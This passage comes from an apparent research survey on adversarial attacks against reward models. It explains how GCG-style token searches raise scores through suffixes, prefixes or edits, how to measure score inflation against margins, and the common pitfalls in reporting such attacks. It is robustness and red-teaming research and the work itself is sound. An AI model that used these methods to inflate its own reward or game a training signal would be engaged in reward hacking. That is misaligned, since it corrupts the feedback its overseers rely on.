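A loss based only on the score does not limit how the text changes, so the attacker must also choose which tokens the search can change. Researchers use four designs for this restriction. In the examples below, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the original response is wrong.

| Design | What the attacker may change | Example of the attacked text |
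|---|---|---|
| Free response | Every token of the response | 20 unrelated tokens and nothing else |
| Edit budget | Any token, up to a set number of edits | "The capital is Canberra." |
| Suffix | Only tokens added after the response | "The capital is Sydney." plus 20 tokens |
| Inserted block | Only tokens added elsewhere, such as before the response | 20 tokens plus "The capital is Sydney." |

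The free-response design has no original response to preserve. Christian and colleagues used it for their GCG runs. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) also used it in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, but they trained a language model to produce the text. A high score shows that the reward model overrates some worthless text, but not whether an attacker could make a particular wrong answer outscore a right one. There is no score from before the attack, so the result has to be compared with something else, such as the score of a competent answer to the same prompt.

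With an edit budget, the search starts from a real response, so the score increase can be measured against that response's score. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) edits the rejected response for up to 512 steps and counts the attack as successful when the edited version outscores the chosen response. However, an edit can improve the response, and a good reward model should then raise the score. In the table, changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" corrects the answer in a single swap. A search is less likely to correct a long response with several faults by chance, but a budget of hundreds of swaps can replace much of the text. Someone therefore has to check that the edited response is still worse than the chosen one.

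The suffix design separates the attacker's contribution from the response. If $s$ is the suffix and $y \oplus s$ is the response with the suffix attached, the score inflation is

$$\Delta = r(x, y \oplus s) - r(x, y).$$

The two inputs differ only in $s$, so $s$ accounts for the whole rise in score. The baseline has to be the response without a suffix, because GCG begins with a placeholder suffix that may well lower the score. In the illustration by Zou and colleagues, the placeholder is a row of exclamation marks. If the response scores 2.0 alone, 0.6 with the exclamation marks and 5.0 with the finished attack, the inflation is 3.0. Measuring from the start of the search would give 4.4.

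An inserted block allows the same subtraction, but its tokens come before some or all of the response and can change what the response means. For example, placing "It is false that" before "the capital is Sydney" turns a false sentence into a true one.

An attacker can't raise a solution's score with a suffix under some process reward models, and has to insert tokens earlier. *Reward Under Attack* scores a whole solution under Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by its lowest step score, because developers trained that model to find the first wrong step. If the steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the solution scores 0.2. The model's attention is causal, so tokens after the solution can't change the 0.2, and the minimum can't rise above it. *Reward Under Attack* inserts its tokens between the question and the solution for this model. It uses a suffix for the Skywork process reward models, where the last step's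 score is the score of the whole solution.

### Freezing everything except the suffix

In a suffix attack, GCG may change only the tokens at the 20 suffix positions. With a reward model, these positions come between the response and a few formatting tokens that close it, and the scalar head uses the hidden state at the last formatting token.

The code computes the gradient only at the suffix positions, or computes it everywhere and masks the rest. It makes shortlists only for the suffix positions, so the search never tries swapping a word in the response, even though the gradient there may be large and the swap might raise the score a great deal.

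Each swap replaces one token with another, so the suffix keeps its length and the search cannot raise the score by making the text longer. This matters because many reward models favour long responses. The suffix still makes the response 20 tokens longer than the original. Scoring a random suffix of the same length shows how much of the change comes from length alone.

Because attention is causal, the suffix does not change the hidden states of the prompt and response. It affects the score only through the formatting tokens after it, which now attend to 20 more positions. A prefix, however, can change the hidden state at every token of the response.

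### How position affects the attack

Eddoubi and colleagues found with Qwen and Mistral that neither end of the request is reliably better for placing a jailbreak string. They also tested each string at the opposite end from where they had optimised it. On Vicuna-7B, strings optimised as prefixes succeeded on 83% of requests when they stayed in front, and on 99% when success at either end counted.

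Models that produce their output from the last hidden state of a fixed text may behave more predictably. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on a sentiment classifier built from Pythia-1.4B, with a two-class linear head on the last token. They added 10 tokens to each of 100 film reviews and ran 10 steps with 128 candidates per step. The attack flipped 97% of correctly classified reviews when the tokens were a suffix, 58% when they were a block placed 90% of the way through the review, and 26% when they were a prefix. They attribute this order to distance from the output, because tokens further back reach the last hidden state only through attention.

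A reward model has the same architecture apart from the size of the head, so a suffix probably still beats a prefix, though the size of the gap may change. He and colleagues describe no closing marker after the suffix. If there was none, the attacker chooses the token whose hidden state goes into the head, whereas a reward model with a chat template ends with a fixed marker that the attacker can't change. The search also ran for only ten steps, and a prefix might catch up in 500.

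He and colleagues tried to defend the classifier by correcting the hidden state at the final position alone, but the attack still succeeded because attention carried the effect of the earlier suffix tokens into later layers. Correcting a window of positions at the end worked much better.

Training a model to resist adversarial tokens at one position doesn't guarantee that it will resist them at another. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on examples with GCG suffixes and then attacked them at other positions. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the tokens came 90% of the way through the text, but no model size reliably resisted a prefix. A reward model that resists suffixes may therefore still be vulnerable to adversarial tokens at the start of a response.

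### Token sequences that no text produces

GCG searches over token IDs, the integers that stand for tokens, but most systems accept text and convert it to IDs themselves, so the optimised IDs may decode to text that encodes to different IDs.

Suppose the vocabulary contains "air", "port" and "airport", and the search finds that "air" followed by "port" gives a score of 9. The pair decodes to "airport", which the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, encodes as the single token "airport". The score with that token might be 3, in which case an attacker could not get the score of 9 by submitting text.

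The usual filter decodes each candidate, encodes the result, and keeps the candidate only if the IDs match:

$$\text{encode}(\text{decode}(s)) = s$$

Geisler and colleagues point out that if every candidate in a step fails the retokenization check, standard GCG keeps them all. The attacker should therefore decode the final tokens to text, re-encode that text and report its score.

Checking the suffix by itself misses merges at its edges. If a response ends in "sun" and the suffix starts with "flower", the suffix passes the check, but the full text contains "sunflower". The attack has then changed the last word of a response it was supposed to leave alone. Llama and Gemma tokenisers treat "flower" and " flower", with a leading space, as different tokens, so a suffix that starts with a space would avoid this merge.

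*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing chatbots, filters candidates by encoding the whole conversation at once and checking all of it. Over 3,000 GCG runs, this filter removed 56.4% of candidates, compared with 54.7% for nanoGCG, a common implementation that checks less. The average difference is small, but it affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that passed nanoGCG's check were unreachable.

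If the code draws 512 copies and doesn't replace the ones any such filter rejects, about 223 are left to evaluate, so the search is less than half as wide as its settings suggest. Two papers that both report 512 candidates may therefore have run attacks of different strength.

Whether the search needs the filter depends on how text reaches the reward model. Zhang and colleagues decode their attacker's output and apply the reward model's own template and tokeniser before scoring, so every score they report belongs to a real text. Some training pipelines may instead pass the language model's token IDs directly to a reward model with the same tokeniser. The reward model could then receive "air" followed by "port", even if the tokeniser would encode "airport" as one token, and the filter would hide a real weakness.

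### Tokens the attacker may not use

Vocabularies contain special tokens that mark the start of a turn, the end of a text or padding. An attack that uses them often exploits the scoring code rather than the reward model's judgement. A suffix with turn markers could end the response and add a fake message in which the user praises it. If the code finds the end of the text by looking for the first padding token, a padding token in the suffix makes it take the score too early. Carefully built systems prevent these attacks by encoding user text so that no typed string becomes a special token.

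Vocabularies also contain reserved tokens, which developers set aside for later use. Most of Llama 3's 256 special tokens are reserved. Reserved tokens hardly appear in training, so their effect on the score is close to arbitrary.

Attackers usually exclude both groups from the shortlist by first setting their gradients to infinity. This removes few candidates, because 256 tokens are about 0.2% of the Llama 3 vocabulary. The other kinds of search need the same rule. He et al. draw the tokens for their random baseline only from the non-special vocabulary, and one version of Zhang et al.'s attack scrambles the vocabulary but leaves the special tokens in place.

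Many GCG implementations can also exclude tokens with non-ASCII characters (anything beyond unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation). The resulting strings are easier to print, copy and inspect. The restriction also removes tokens that hold only some of a character's bytes, which rarely survive decoding and re-encoding. It excludes far more of the vocabulary than the special-token rule, especially in multilingual models, but it may not weaken the search much if helpful swaps are as widespread as *ADAPT* found in its experiments.

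For reward models, a better reason to keep non-ASCII tokens in the search is that a language model in RLHF can produce text in any script it knows. An ASCII-only search would have missed at least some of the high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, which included tokens from several languages.

### Fluency penalties and their cost

A simple filter can catch nonsensical suffixes by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For a suffix of $m$ tokens,

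$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(s_i \mid \text{text before } s_i)\Big).$$

An attacker who wants to pass the filter can add the average in the exponent, call it $N(s)$, to the loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -r(x, y \oplus s) + \lambda N(s)$$

If suffix A scores 12 with $N = 9$ (a perplexity of about 8,100) and suffix B scores 8 with $N = 4$ (about 55), the search prefers A when $\lambda$ is below 0.8 and the more fluent B when it is above. Different reward models don't share a scale, so a $\lambda$ copied from another paper may have no effect or outweigh the score. Geisler and colleagues ran GCG with no fluency term.

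Another way to get fluent text is to restrict the candidates. BEAST, one of the attacks that Howe and colleagues ran on classifiers, builds a 25-token suffix from left to right. At each step, it draws seven likely next tokens from a small language model for each of seven partial suffixes, then keeps the best seven of the 49 results. On a random sample of texts, its suffixes got past a perplexity filter that Howe and colleagues had built. They treat BEAST as weaker than GCG, although it tests about 1,200 candidates per run and a ten-step GCG search tests 1,280. BEAST also doesn't use gradients, so fluency may not be the only reason for the difference.

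The evidence closest to reward models comes from Tamber and colleagues, who found no penalty for fluency. They compared gradient-guided HotFlip swaps with swaps proposed by a masked language model, which fills a gap with words that fit the text on both sides. All the attacks used the same beam search, and a failed attack counted as 512 steps.

| Target | HotFlip: success (average steps) | Masked-model swaps: success (average steps) |
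|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) |
| Reranker | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) |
| Reward model | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) |

Natural-looking swaps were slower than HotFlip on the retriever and on the reranker, a model that scores a query and passage together. On the reward model, they succeeded more often than HotFlip and took about half as many steps. Each swap fits its context when the search makes it, but after dozens of swaps the whole response may no longer read well, and these figures don't measure readability. The figures also come from edits to the response, so they don't show how much a perplexity penalty would weaken a GCG suffix.

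### Is an intact response an unchanged one?

Adding a suffix leaves every word of the original response in place, so its facts, reasoning and mistakes don't change. But the reward model is supposed to predict which response a person would prefer, and the person would read the suffix too. An answer followed by 20 tokens of gibberish is worse than the same answer without them, because it looks careless and the reader has to work out whether the ending means anything.

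A sound reward model should therefore lower the score, or at least not raise it:

$$r(x, y \oplus s) \le r(x, y) \quad \text{for irrelevant } s$$

Tamber and colleagues state the general form of this rule, that an adversarial variant should not score higher than its clean counterpart, and also use it as a training penalty.

The rule lets us test for failures without new human labels. Adding junk can't make a response better, so we know the correct order of the two texts in advance and can use any response, good or bad, as a test case. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a junk suffix raises the score by 2, the reward model assigns a probability of $\sigma(2)$, about 88%, to a person preferring the version with the junk.

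Howe and colleagues similarly assume that their suffixes don't change the correct label of a text. In two of their tasks this holds by construction, and in the others they checked a random sample by hand.

A rise of 0.01 shouldn't count as a failure, because harmless changes also move scores a little. When *Reward Under Attack* made solutions wordier without changing the mathematics, the scores of a Skywork process reward model changed by −0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise should count as a failure only if it is larger than this kind of variation.

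Some suffixes do improve a response. A reader may like a polite closing line, and a two-sentence summary can help after a long explanation. Twenty tokens are also enough for "Correction: the capital is Canberra, not Sydney," which makes the response much better without changing any of the original words. The rule covers only irrelevant additions, so someone still has to check that the suffix is irrelevant.

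When the original response stays in place, a reader only has to check whether the suffix improves it. For most GCG suffixes this takes a glance, which is much less work than comparing two full responses. An attacker can also attach the suffix to answers to unrelated questions. For example, a correction about Canberra is useless after a recipe, so a sound reward model would not raise the recipe's score. If the score rises anyway, useful content can't be the reason. Irrelevant text doesn't usually raise the score. When Tamber and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences into good responses, the score rose in only 2.33% of cases.

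A polite closing line is harder to rule out because it fits after almost any answer. Annotators may have preferred responses that end with one, in which case the reward model learned from its training data to score such responses slightly higher. But courtesy matters much less than correctness, so if adding "I hope this helps!" makes a wrong answer score above a right one, the reward model has failed, even though people like the phrase.

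The objection is stronger for more fluent attacks because they may improve the response. A well-formed sentence may contain something useful, and a swap that fits its context may fix a mistake, whereas a row of fragments is plainly junk. Some of the masked-model successes against the reward model could be real improvements that the automatic success criterion counts as attacks. Fluent attacks are closer to what a language model would write, but they lose part of the test's main advantage because people once again have to read the results.

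## Measuring score inflation against the gap between good and bad responses

A suffix that raises a response's score by 5 points might barely change a reward model's rankings or might overturn most of them, depending on how far apart the model scores good and bad responses. Zhang and colleagues scored GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, and got an average of 17.48. Strings of random tokens averaged −3.42. A 5-point rise is just under a quarter of that gap. On a reward model that predicts human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, the same rise would be larger than the whole scale.

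### What training fixes and what it leaves free

The zero point that Bradley-Terry training leaves free can be different for every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, prove this by adding a number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

$$r'(x, y_c) - r'(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

The added number cancels, so $r$ and $r'$ have the same loss, the same accuracy and the same ranking of the responses to each prompt.

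Score inflation is a difference between two scores on one prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels there too. Comparing an attacked response to prompt $x$ with a good response to another prompt $x'$ leaves a term $c(x) - c(x')$, which may be larger than the effect of the attack.

Regression training, in which the reward model learns to match ratings of single responses, does fix the zero point. For $n$ responses to one prompt with scores $r_j$, ratings $h_j$ and errors $e_j = r_j - h_j$, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error into two parts:

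$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

Suppose two responses have ratings of 3 and 1, and the model scores them 5 and 3. The gap between the responses is right, so it contributes 0 to the mean squared error. The average score is 2 points too high, which contributes 4. The Bradley-Terry loss would ignore the error in the average.

The scale of the scores also varies between models, and this affects inflation. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 3 triples every inflation figure without changing any rankings. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on scale, but once a model ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly, longer training can keep lowering the loss by widening the scale.

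Changing the loss can also change the scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained with a loss that subtracts the gap between the two human ratings from the score margin inside the sigmoid. If the ratings differ by 2, a pair needs a margin of 3.5 to get the same loss as a margin of 1.5 under the ordinary version.

Popular open models use a mix of these methods. The Skywork models learned from pairs, ArmoRM and URM from ratings, and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward from both. QRM-Gemma-2-27B uses quantile regression, which estimates a range of possible scores for a response instead of a single score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a model that scores several objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. An extra point of helpfulness can add more to the final score on one prompt than on another,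 so the scale changes from prompt to prompt.

### How much of the score belongs to the prompt

The prompt offsets are large in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to score the validation set of HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated responses. They estimated the share of variance in each model's scores that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. For the human ratings of the same responses, that share was about zero.

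This affects anyone who divides score inflation by the standard deviation of all a model's scores. That standard deviation includes differences between prompts, so it is larger than the typical spread among responses to one prompt. The last column below is calculated from the share $s$ as $1/\sqrt{1 - s}$.

| Reward model | Learned from | Share of variance between prompts | One pooled standard deviation, in within-prompt ones |
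|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 0.34 | 1.23 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Pairs | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 0.51 | 1.43 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 0.53 | 1.46 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 0.64 | 1.67 |

An inflation of 3 pooled standard deviations is about 3.7 within-prompt standard deviations on URM and 5.0 on Tulu-3. The pooled figure alone would make the two models look equally vulnerable.

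*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that if scores follow a bell curve around a different average for each prompt, the expected gap between two responses is larger when they answer different prompts. A margin taken across prompts therefore overstates the gap an attack has to close.

The offsets contain some signal. On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in which the human ratings do vary by prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each model to pick the best 30% of responses across all prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score made the selection worse for all six models. Someone filtering a dataset should probably keep the offsets, but the offsets don't show whether a suffix can raise a bad answer's score above that of a good answer to the same prompt.

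### Counting the pairs that flip

The margin is the amount an attack has to overcome. If a pair has margin $m$ and the attack raises the rejected response by $a$, the new margin is

$$m' = r(x, y_c) - \big(r(x, y_r) + a\big) = m - a.$$

The rejected response outscores the chosen one when $m - a$ is negative. A constant inflation of $a$ therefore flips every pair whose margin lies between 0 and $a$, and no others. For five pairs and an inflation of 3:

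| Margin before | Margin after | Model's probability for the chosen response, before | After | Flipped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 62% | 8% | Yes |
| 1 | −2 | 73% | 12% | Yes |
| 2 | −1 | 88% | 27% | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 98% | 73% | No |
| 8 | 5 | 99.97% | 99.3% | No |

The attack flips three of five pairs, or 60%. If every score were twice as large, the margins would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the inflation would be 6, and the same three pairs would flip. The share of flipped pairs is therefore comparable across reward models with different scales, provided that they are tested on the same pairs.

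Dividing the inflation by a typical margin also removes the scale. The median margin is a better choice than the mean here because, when the model ranks every pair correctly, a constant inflation above the median flips at least half of the pairs. The median of the five margins is 2, so the ratio is 1.5. The single margin of 8 pulls the mean up to 3.1, which gives a ratio of 0.97 and wrongly suggests that the inflation is slightly smaller than a typical margin.

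The ratio can distinguish between attacks that have the same flip count. Inflations of 9 and 90 both flip all five pairs, but their ratios are 4.5 and 45. The flip count handles uneven attacks better. Suppose one attack adds 3 points to each of the five rejected responses, and another adds 15 points to one of them and nothing to the rest. Both have an average inflation of 3, but the second flips only one pair. A study should therefore compare each response's inflation with that response's own margin.

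The flip share also depends on whether you count pairs or prompts. Suppose a prompt has one chosen and three rejected responses, with margins of 1, 4 and 8. An inflation of 3 flips one of the three pairs, but it also changes which response scores highest, so the flip share is 33% by pairs and 100% by prompts.

### Changing both responses at once

Some tests change both responses and ask whether their order stays the same. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the inputs of a preference benchmark in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or wrapping the text in quotation marks. If a tilde marks the altered text, a robust reward model satisfies

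$$\mathbb{I}[r(x, y_c) > r(x, y_r)] = \mathbb{I}[r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_c) > r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_r)],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. They chose this ranking criterion over the raw change in score because an alteration can legitimately lower a score. Stray quotation marks make an answer slightly worse, for instance, but they make both answers worse and shouldn't change which one is better.

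This criterion would miss a suffix that adds 10 points to every response, because the order of the responses wouldn't change. That suffix would be a serious problem in RLHF, since a language model that started using it would gain 10 points over its earlier responses without improving. Wu and colleagues note that some of their alterations changed the scores drastically while accuracy hardly fell. A few of the alterations do treat the two responses differently, such as one that adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one.

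The main measure is the drop in accuracy, which is a net figure. If a model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly, and an alteration makes it misrank 10 of those but correctly rank 6 of the others, accuracy falls by 4 points even though 16 preferences changed. Someone studying an attack should count the newly misranked pairs separately.

### Scores standardised against ordinary responses

A third measure needs no chosen response. The researcher samples several ordinary responses to the same prompt, computes the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ of their scores, and places the attacked response on that scale:

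$$z = \frac{r(x, y \oplus s) - \mu_x}{\sigma_x}$$

Suppose ordinary responses average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A bad response that scores 1 has a $z$ of −2. If a suffix lifts its score to 7, its $z$ is +2, higher than that of nearly all the ordinary responses. Subtracting the mean cancels the prompt offset, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful if the response has a $z$-score above 0 on the model under attack and below −1.96 on a stronger "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement. They describe the second condition as the bottom 5% of ordinary responses, although in a normal distribution it is closer to 2.5%.

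They added this strict test because an attack can pass a looser one by chance when the two responses are similar. The looser test requires only that the two models rank the responses in opposite orders. One weak attack, which swaps words for synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts by the looser test and on none by the strict one.

The result depends on which responses count as ordinary and how many there are. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski computed prompt averages from responses by different small language models, and the choice of model changed how much worse their selections became. With 8 samples from a bell curve, the estimate of $\sigma_x$ is typically off by about 27%, and with 100 by about 7%.

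A $z$ of 2 also may not mean the same thing on every prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. Evenly spaced scores would fall on a straight line, but for most prompts the points strayed from it by amounts that varied with the prompt. Reporting the rank avoids this problem, but ranks stop being informative once an attacked response beats all the samples, which is when the size of the inflation becomes interesting.

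### What the benchmarks publish

The margins of popular models on a standard benchmark would make all these measures easier to use. RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in a paper of the same name, is a natural place to look for them, but its results by category are accuracies. In five of its six categories, each prompt has one chosen and three rejected responses, and the model must give the chosen one the highest score. Random guessing gets 25%. These are the results for five open reward models, in percent:

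| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 68.8 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 91.8 | 97.6 | 76.5 |

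Accuracy is the share of prompts on which all three margins are above zero. It doesn't measure how large the margins are. A model with margins of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 and a model on the same scale with margins of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 both have 100% accuracy, but an inflation of 3 flips three pairs on the first and none on the second. Accuracy is low on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, because many bad responses there outscore the good one before any attack.

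The Ties category comes closer to measuring margins. Each of its 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several correct answers. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones. If "red" scores 6.0, "green" 5.2 and "brown" 3.5, the model passes, because brown is 1.7 below green while the two correct answers differ by only 0.8. This compares the margin with harmless variation on the same prompt, but the published score doesn't show how large the gaps are.

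*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports accuracies on seven benchmarks. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama model gets 96.4% on the original RewardBench, 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and 77.3% on a set of human preferences. A flip rate measured on one of these sets won't apply to the others.

The scores of 17.48 and −3.42 that Zhang and colleagues report for one named model give a rough sense of scale. Their difference of 20.9 separates a strong answer from random tokens. The typical margin in a preference dataset is probably much smaller, because the rejected responses are usually coherent and on topic.

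Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use "margin" in their column headings for the drop in a response's score when they pair it with a random wrong prompt, not for the gap between good and bad responses. The drop is 1.09 pooled standard deviations for Tulu-3 and 3.65 for ArmoRM, so an inflation of 2 pooled standard deviations would more than cancel the penalty for answering the wrong question on Tulu-3 but not on ArmoRM.

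An attacker can compute an open model's margins directly. The five categories of RewardBench 2 with four responses per prompt contain 1,763 prompts, so scoring all the responses takes 7,052 forward passes, about as many as 14 steps of GCG with 512 candidates per step.

### Leaving out pairs the model already gets wrong

A pair with a negative margin can't flip, because the rejected response already scores higher. Studies therefore often drop such pairs, but the resulting success rate depends heavily on how they handle them. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and an attack flips 40 of those. The attack succeeded on 50% of the pairs that could flip, accuracy fell by 40 points, and the rejected response now scores higher in 60% of all pairs. A paper could report any of these three numbers as the attack's effect.

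Dropping pairs with negative margins also raises the median margin. For example, the median of −2, −1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 is 1, but without the two negative margins it is 2. The ratio of an inflation of 3 to the median margin then falls from 3 to 1.5, even though the attack is the same.

Tamber and colleagues filtered more strictly. They removed any RewardBench 2 prompt on which at least one tested model scored a rejected response above the chosen one, then drew 100 prompts from the rest. Using the same prompts for every model makes the comparison fair. But the filter removes harder prompts, so the remaining ones probably have larger margins than the benchmark as a whole, and the attack would likely need fewer edits on the full set.

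### Reading score gaps as probabilities

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rise of 5 points means the reward model predicts a probability of $\sigma(5)$, or 99.3%, that a person prefers the version with the suffix. This prediction can be badly wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single score has no probabilistic meaning by itself and that any use that needs reliable confidence requires extra calibration.

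*WildReward* (2026) calibrates reward margins on RM-Bench, another preference benchmark. It uses half the data to fit two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that turn a margin $m$ into a confidence of $\sigma(\alpha m + \beta)$. It then uses the other half to measure expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model's scores were too spread out and the fit gave $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0$, a margin of 5 would mean a confidence of 88% instead of 99.3%.

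*WildReward* also found that the size of the margin predicts well whether the model ranks a pair correctly. But those pairs are ordinary answers, so a fit on them provides no evidence about a 20-token gibberish suffix. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measured calibration error separately on shifted text, including changes in the language of the prompt or response, because good calibration on familiar text doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. A GCG suffix is a more extreme case, since the search selects text because the model overrates it.

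Probabilities also make large inflations hard to tell apart. A rise of 5 gives 99.3% and a rise of 25 gives just under 100%, although the second rise is five times as large in units of the median margin.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

GCG's results vary with the random seed, so researchers often run it several times and keep the best suffix. If each run flips a pair with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, at least one of $k$ runs flips it with probability $1 - (1 - p)^k$. With $p = 0.2$ and ten runs, this is 89%, so two papers could report success rates of 20% and 89% for the same search.

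Picking the best attempt raises scores even without any search. Zhang and colleagues scored eight random strings for each prompt. The average score was −3.42, but the average of the best string for each prompt was −2.33, so choosing the best of eight added 1.09 points. They avoid this problem by reporting the minimum, mean and maximum, and by computing the attack success rate over individual outputs instead of the best one per prompt.

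Keeping the best attempt is a reasonable model of a real attacker who can query the reward model many times. A study that does this has to state the number of attempts and give the baseline the same number. Bukharin and colleagues kept the best of four attacks per prompt for their own method and gave two rival methods 50 attempts each, so the extra attempts favoured the rivals.

Too small a search budget distorts results in the opposite direction. Tamber and colleagues found that reward models can look robust only because the search stopped early, so they allowed up to 512 steps.

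An attacker who wants one suffix to work on many prompts might try 50 suffixes on 100 prompts and report the highest flip rate, but part of that rate comes from luck on those particular prompts. Choosing the suffix on one set of prompts and measuring its flip rate on a separate set removes this bias.

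## Experiments that optimise the whole response

Christian and colleagues let GCG change every token of the response on one reward model. They had first scored every possible one-token response on ten models, so the best score at that length is known and can be compared with GCG's.

### Scoring every token

The ten models came from the January 2025 RewardBench leaderboard. Nine were in the top twenty, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. The prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so a one-token reply is reasonable. Scoring every one-token reply takes about 256,000 forward passes for a model with Gemma's vocabulary, as many as a GCG run of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. Scoring every two-token reply would take about 65 billion.

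On the smallest model, GRM-Gemma2-2B, the best token was "LOVE" at 4.594, and a version that differs only in its leading space scored 4.562. A racial slur and words for sexual violence had the lowest score, −9.625. Across tokens shared by the Gemma and Llama vocabularies, the average was −5.28 with a standard deviation of 1.40, so "LOVE" is about seven standard deviations above the average and the lowest tokens are about three below it.

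The scores of all ten models have a longer tail on the high side, so a search for high scores has few good tokens to find. On GRM-Gemma2-2B, the 22 best tokens score 3.859 or more. An attacker who drew 512 tokens at random from the vocabulary would have about a 4% chance of including any of the 22.

The models differ widely in their score scales and token rankings. The average token scored −30.4 on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and 16.6 on QRM-Llama3.1-8B. GRM-Llama3.2-3B, from the same developer as the 2-billion-parameter model, ranked "freedom" highest and a fragment of testing code lowest. On GRM-Llama3-8B, Christian and colleagues found that the second-highest of 128,000 tokens was the special one that marks the end of a text, which amounts to an empty answer.

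### A known optimum at length one

A gradient search on a reward model can end at a low score either because the model is hard to fool or because the search failed to find a high-scoring response. For one-token responses, the exhaustive search can distinguish these cases. If GCG optimises a single token against GRM-Gemma2-2B and stops at "sonder" (4.219), it has missed the optimum by 0.375, so the low score is due to the search.

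With one position and a shortlist of 256 tokens, the attacker can test every token on it, so GCG finds "LOVE" if the gradient ever ranks it in the top 256. A random ranking would put it there once in 1,000 tries. Christian and colleagues don't report this test because their GCG searches start at two tokens, but they have published their code and the scores.

Nobody knows the optimum at longer lengths, but the attacker can still check whether any single-token swap would raise the finished string's score. This requires scoring every possible replacement at each position while holding the other tokens fixed, which takes 768,000 passes for a three-token string on Gemma. Even if no swap raises the score, a better string may exist two swaps away.

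### Why short searches go in circles

Christian and colleagues modified nanoGCG for their GCG searches so that it minimises the squared distance between the score and a target. For plain GCG, this works like maximising the score directly, as long as the target is higher than the search can reach. They also added the changes from Faster-GCG, because the original algorithm tended to loop on strings of two to five tokens.

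GCG can accept a swap that lowers the score, so it can cycle between the same strings. Suppose string A scores 5 and one swap turns it into string B, which scores 6. If the best swap on B's shortlist leads back to A, the search returns to A and can alternate between the two until its steps run out.

The search is much more likely to enter this loop when the string is short. With two positions and 256 shortlisted tokens at each, there are 512 possible swaps, and 512 random draws have about a 63% chance of including any particular one. With 20 positions, that chance is just under 10%. Both swaps in the loop are therefore drawn about 40% of the time in a two-token search and less than 1% of the time in a 20-token search.

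*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids evaluating the same string twice by keeping a record of every string the search has evaluated. If a random swap produces a string on the record, the algorithm discards it and draws again until the batch is full. On jailbreak suffixes, Li, Li and colleagues found that about 6% of the strings GCG evaluates are repeats, or roughly 15,000 in a standard run of 256,000. The method therefore saves little on long suffixes and is mainly useful on short ones.

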